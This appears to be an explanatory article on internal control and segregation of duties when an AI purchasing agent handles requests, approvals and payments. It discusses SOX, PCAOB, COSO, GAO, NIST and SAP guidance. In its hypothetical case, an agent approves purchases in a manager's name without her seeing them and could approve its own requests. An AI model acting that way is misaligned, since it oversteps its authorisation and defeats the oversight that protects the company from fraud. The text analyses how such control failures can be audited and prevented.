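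A standing approval can spare Mara the most repetitive requests. AWS accepts such approvals for routine operations if the company limits each one to a specific action, records it and can withdraw it. Riskier operations should either have no standing approval or have it reconfirmed at fixed intervals. Mara's permission in May for X to approve "routine requests" was too broad because X decided what was routine. She could instead allow up to £300 of printer paper a month from one named supplier, paid to one bank account, until the end of December. She would then be judging the arrangement as a whole, and someone would still need to check that the paper arrived.

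## What do standards, regulators and auditors require?

In the United States, the main legal duty comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the management of a public company to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also report on that control. Section 404 does not mention segregation of duties, but a company needs it, or a control that serves the same purpose, because otherwise large errors in its accounts could go unnoticed.

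### Law, frameworks and advice

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies, who must follow its *AS 2201* (2007) when they audit internal control. They must judge the controls by the same recognised framework that management used. This is usually the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013) from COSO, a private body sponsored by five professional associations. Under this framework, management separates incompatible duties or, where that is impractical, chooses alternative controls.

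COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, published in February 2026, applies the framework to language models and agents. The paper has no legal force, and COSO warns readers not to use it as a substitute for professional advice.

Federal executive agencies must follow GAO's Green Book, whose current edition took effect in fiscal year 2026. Morrison, who oversaw the revision at GAO, says state governments, non-profit organisations and others may adopt it. Federal agencies must also use NIST's security catalogue, which contains control AC-5. Most private companies use the catalogue by choice or because a contract requires it.

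Unofficial advice sometimes overstates the law. *Control 2.8*, from the same personal project as *Control 2.26*, lists segregation of duties as a requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley, although the PCAOB accepts alternative controls that work. More usefully, it recommends that four different people create, review, approve and deploy each agent that serves a whole enterprise, which would stop Ines from changing X alone. It also warns that checks on user groups can miss programs that log in with their own credentials, because those programs may not belong to any group.

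| Text | Status | Whom or what the wording concerns | Does it apply to an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 (2002) | Law for public companies | Management and the auditor | Yes, if the agent affects the accounts |
| AS 2201 (2007) | Binding on auditors | Persons who perform controls, and automated controls | Yes, but the auditor must decide how to classify it |
| COSO framework (2013) | Recognised framework | Duties and the controls over them | Yes, through the company's controls |
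| COSO guidance (2026) | Advice | AI systems and the people who configure or review them | Yes, directly |
| Green Book (2025) | Binding on federal executive agencies | People and automated processes | By interpretation |
| NIST AC-5 (2020) | Part of a catalogue that federal agencies must use | Individuals or roles | Yes, if the organisation writes its rules to include agents |
| *Control 2.8* (2026) | Advice | People who build and release agents | Only to building agents, not to their work |

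### Can an agent break a rule about people?

GAO wants management to divide duties among "different people", NIST refers to individuals or roles, and the PCAOB expects auditors to consider whether "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence" perform a control. A company that argues X cannot breach segregation of duties because it is not a person would also have to accept that nobody approved request 7031. GAO's Green Book allows only "persons acting within the scope of their authority" to authorise and execute transactions. X approved the request in Mara's name, and Mara never saw it.

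The literal reading is too strict, since GAO also accepts fully automated controls. A better question is which person authorised the purchase, and how specifically. Mara did so only in general terms when she let X approve routine requests. GAO's rule for information technology is more relevant, because it calls for separating duties so that individuals cannot control all critical stages of a process or override automated ones. Ines could do both if she could rewrite X's instructions while X held all three credentials.

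AC-5 lets each organisation list the duties to be separated, so a company could write its own rule that no agent may perform both s2 and s3, whatever accounts it uses. According to Open Security Architecture, AC-5 depends on other controls over accounts, access and identification. Enforcing the rule is harder than writing it, because those controls will not stop X from using several accounts unless the company also records who controls each account.

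In its discussion of AC-5, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST also says that security staff who administer access control should not administer audit functions. Ines would breach this if she managed X's credentials and also controlled the server that stores its log.

### COSO's advice on agents

COSO leaves segregation of duties in ordinary business software to existing guidance and concentrates on what AI adds. Its most direct recommendation is that anyone who can configure an AI system should not also approve or review its outputs. The company follows this advice if Ines maintains X and Mara approves its requests but cannot change its settings.

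COSO also warns that agents can create hidden conflicts by changing how work moves through a process. Suppose X sends each request to the manager who knows most about the product. A manager who asks X for a specialist printer may then receive her own request for approval. COSO recommends simulating routing changes before using them, requiring several people to approve them, and auditing where requests actually went. The audit would catch the manager who approved her own request, and it would also catch X approving its own requests if the records name the controller as well as the account. COSO does not explain how to count one agent that uses several accounts.

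COSO's guidance also covers reliance on AI, which occurs when management depends on the system's output as evidence that a financial control works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries based only on its results. The company should then keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it sampled cases, and record how it resolved exceptions. If the manager repeats the matching for all or some of the entries, COSO does not count this as reliance, and the company may need less evidence about the AI.

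By the same test, Mara relies on X if she approves the laptops from its summary alone, but not if she checks the quotation and bank details herself. COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, but given the studies of correlated errors, a company should probably test whether its models are independent.

### What SAP promises about its agents

In a compliance brief of 17 June, SAP (2026) describes the controls on Joule Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks inside SAP's business software. Each agent has its own identity, which SAP manages centrally. When an agent acts for a user, its permissions are a subset of that user's. The log records which agent acted, what permissions it had at the time, what it did or tried to do, and which user had authorised it.

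These commitments are valuable. If one Joule Agent raised a request on behalf of a clerk and approved it on behalf of Mara, the log should show the same agent identity at both steps. However, limiting an agent to part of each user's rights does not separate its duties, because an agent that serves both people may still be able to perform both s2 and s3. The brief does not mention segregation of duties. SAP explains that agents go through the same approval workflows as human users, but not whether those workflows would refuse an approval when the same agent had made the request for someone else.

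SAP leaves more questions open when a workflow crosses several systems. Suppose the supplier record is in SAP, the approval happens in another vendor's tool, and a separate treasury program makes the payment. SAP does not say whether the agent would keep one recognisable identity in all three, whether its permissions elsewhere would still be a subset of the user's, or who would combine the logs. SAP also promises that users can reverse an agent's actions, but reversing a ledger entry does not recover money already paid to a fraudster.

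No single vendor can settle all this, because a company's conflict rules also cover software that the vendor does not run. The company would have to ask each vendor what its logs contain and then link the identities across systems itself.

The brief also discusses the EU's AI Act, which will require record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. Most of the Joule Agents that SAP has so far confirmed as high-risk are in its personnel software. A purchasing agent may therefore fall outside these requirements, but a company's duties under section 404 would not change.

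### Would the control work, and did it?

Suppose the company in the purchase example is listed in the United States and its financial year ends on 31 December. An auditor of its internal control looks for weaknesses that could make the accounts materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to investors. If X paid a sham supplier for 20 laptops, the accounts could show laptops that do not exist.

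The auditor would probably start with a walkthrough, which means following one transaction from its beginning until it reaches the accounts. The auditor uses the same documents and systems as the staff and asks them what they do. For request 7031, the permission report shows no conflict and the log names Mara as the approver. When the auditor asks Mara how she decided, she explains that X decides routine requests, a fact the permission report could not show.

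The next step is to test the design of the control, that is, whether it would prevent or detect a material error if everyone operated it as intended. The result depends on what the company intended:

- If company policy lets X approve its own requests, the design is deficient, because no independent person checks them before payment.
- If the policy requires Mara to decide personally, the design may be sound. The control failed in operation because X decided instead.

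To test whether Mara's control operated, the auditor could ask her about it, watch her work, inspect records or repeat the control. The PCAOB lists these methods from weakest evidence to strongest, and does not accept staff answers alone as sufficient. The auditor could sample requests and compare the controllers at s2 and s3. A single exception does not automatically make a control ineffective, but if X approved every routine request, Mara's control did not operate for those purchases.

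The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly instead of inferring its effectiveness from accounts that appear correct. This is because finding no false payments would not prove that the control works, since there may have been no attempt at fraud.

The company may still have time to correct the problem. Suppose Mara disconnects X in September and P takes over payments. The auditor's opinion on internal control covers the controls in place at the end of the year, so the auditor can test the new controls if they have been running long enough. But the accounts cover the whole year. For purchases between May and September, the auditor cannot rely on an approval that Mara never gave, and may need to examine more of the payments.

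### Is the compensating control precise enough?

When a company argues that another control would have caught the error, the PCAOB allows auditors to count that compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material.

Suppose X handles £12 million of purchases a year and the auditor considers an error of £600,000 material. Every month the finance director compares purchases with the budget and investigates if they are more than £80,000 over. If genuine spending is exactly on budget, false purchases of £70,000 a month would never trigger an investigation. After a year they would total £840,000, so the control is not precise enough.

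Lowering the threshold to £40,000 seems to solve this, because twelve months of undetected false purchases could then total no more than £480,000. But genuine spending may be below budget. If it is £20,000 below every month, false purchases could reach £60,000 a month, or £720,000 a year. In general, if the threshold is $T$ and genuine spending is $u$ below budget each month, the annual total that could escape the review is

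$$12(T+u).$$

The review also has to use reliable figures. If X prepares the monthly report, it could leave out its own false purchases or put them in the wrong category. The finance director should get the payment total from the bank and have someone else reconcile it with the ledger.

A control over individual payments would usually be more precise. For instance, an employee could confirm every new bank account by telephone before the first payment. GAO similarly considers checks more precise when they work at a detailed level, happen consistently and promptly, and relate directly to the process. The telephone check would not catch an unnecessary order from a genuine supplier, so it would compensate for only part of Mara's missing approval.

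### When a gap becomes a material weakness

A deficiency is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or detected in time. The error does not have to be likely or to have happened already. The PCAOB lets auditors judge this possibility without estimating a percentage, but they must consider how much money is exposed.

If X controlled all the purchases in the example and nobody else checked them, a material weakness would be a reasonable finding. If X could buy only £30,000 of stationery a year, its approvals alone could hardly cause an error of £600,000. The company might still want to fix the gap, since a loss can matter to the business without being material to the accounts. An intermediate category, the significant deficiency, covers problems that are less severe than a material weakness but deserve the attention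 of those who oversee financial reporting.

Auditors also consider deficiencies together. Mara's approval may be unreliable, Ines may be able to change X without a second person, and the records may not identify the controller. Together, these problems could allow a large false payment and make it hard to find, so they may amount to a material weakness even if none would be one alone.

If even one material weakness remains at the end of the year, the auditor must normally issue an adverse opinion on internal control. This does not mean the accounts are wrong, because the auditor may have checked enough payments to be satisfied with them.

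### Is the agent a control or a party?

An auditor could treat X's approval as an automated control, like a program that blocks payments that have no matching order, or as the act of a party whose duties need separating. The choice affects how much testing the approval needs.

The argument for treating X as an automated control is that it is software. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than those that depend on a person, provided the company controls access to the program and changes to it. Auditors may be able to rely on last year's test if they confirm that the program has not changed, a method known as benchmarking. COSO likewise advises companies to restrict access to models and their settings and to approve changes to them.

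However, benchmarking suits a program that does the same thing every year. COSO stresses that a language model's outputs are probabilistic and that a vendor's update can change its performance. The PCAOB also recognises that an automated control may depend on data, such as a table of interest rates. X's data include invoices written by outsiders. An auditor could therefore classify X as software and still decide to test it every year.

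The company wanted somebody at s3 to judge whether a purchase was necessary and reasonably priced. The argument for treating X as a party is that if X makes that judgement, it exercises the authority that the rule against one party doing both s2 and s3 was meant to divide. The main objection is that X cannot answer for its decisions as an employee can, so it would be odd to accept its consent as a second person's approval.

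The company can accept this objection and still apply the conflict rules to X, by counting X as a party when it looks for breaches but not accepting X as an independent approver. A simple check that two numbers match could remain an automated control, because X decides very little there. This would be a cautious policy, but neither the PCAOB nor COSO requires it.

Classifying X, the original agent with three credentials, as a party or as an automated control hardly changes the outcome. X breaks all three rules if it is a party, and it checks only its own data if it is an automated control.

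### Organisations with too few staff

Many small companies are private, so section 404 does not apply to them. For those it does cover, the PCAOB recognises that a small accounting team may limit how far a company can separate duties. The auditor then evaluates whether the company's alternative controls are effective. Less formal records may be enough if the auditor can also watch the work or repeat the check. For federal agencies, GAO says that when management cannot use a suitable preventive control, it should strengthen its detective controls and carry them out sooner.

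Suppose a firm has an owner, a bookkeeper and agent X. The owner approves requests, while X creates suppliers and releases payments, which breaks the rule against one party doing both (s1,s4). The firm cannot afford a payment clerk. Instead, the owner could telephone each new supplier and approve the account in the bank's own app, which X cannot use. At ten minutes each, five new suppliers a month would take her 50 minutes. She could also read the bank statement every week, and an outside accountant could compare it with the ledger every month. An auditor would look for evidence that they carried out these checks.

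The firm could let the bookkeeper make requests and have X approve them. For X to count as a separate controller, the owner would at least have to stop the bookkeeper from changing X's instructions.

The owner can usually override any control in such a firm. She could exaggerate its profits to obtain a loan, even though she may have no reason to steal from it. The PCAOB notes that management override can be particularly important at smaller companies, because senior managers perform more of the controls themselves. It suggests more detailed oversight by an audit committee. A firm without a committee could have its outside accountant report serious concerns to another investor or the lender.

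Small companies also tend to use packaged software that they cannot modify, and the PCAOB allows auditors to concentrate on the controls built into it. That restriction is less reassuring if the package contains an agent, because the vendor may still update the model. COSO advises companies to validate vendor updates before deploying them. A small firm that cannot delay an update could turn off the agent's access to payments until the firm has tested the new version on a few correct and deliberately faulty invoices.
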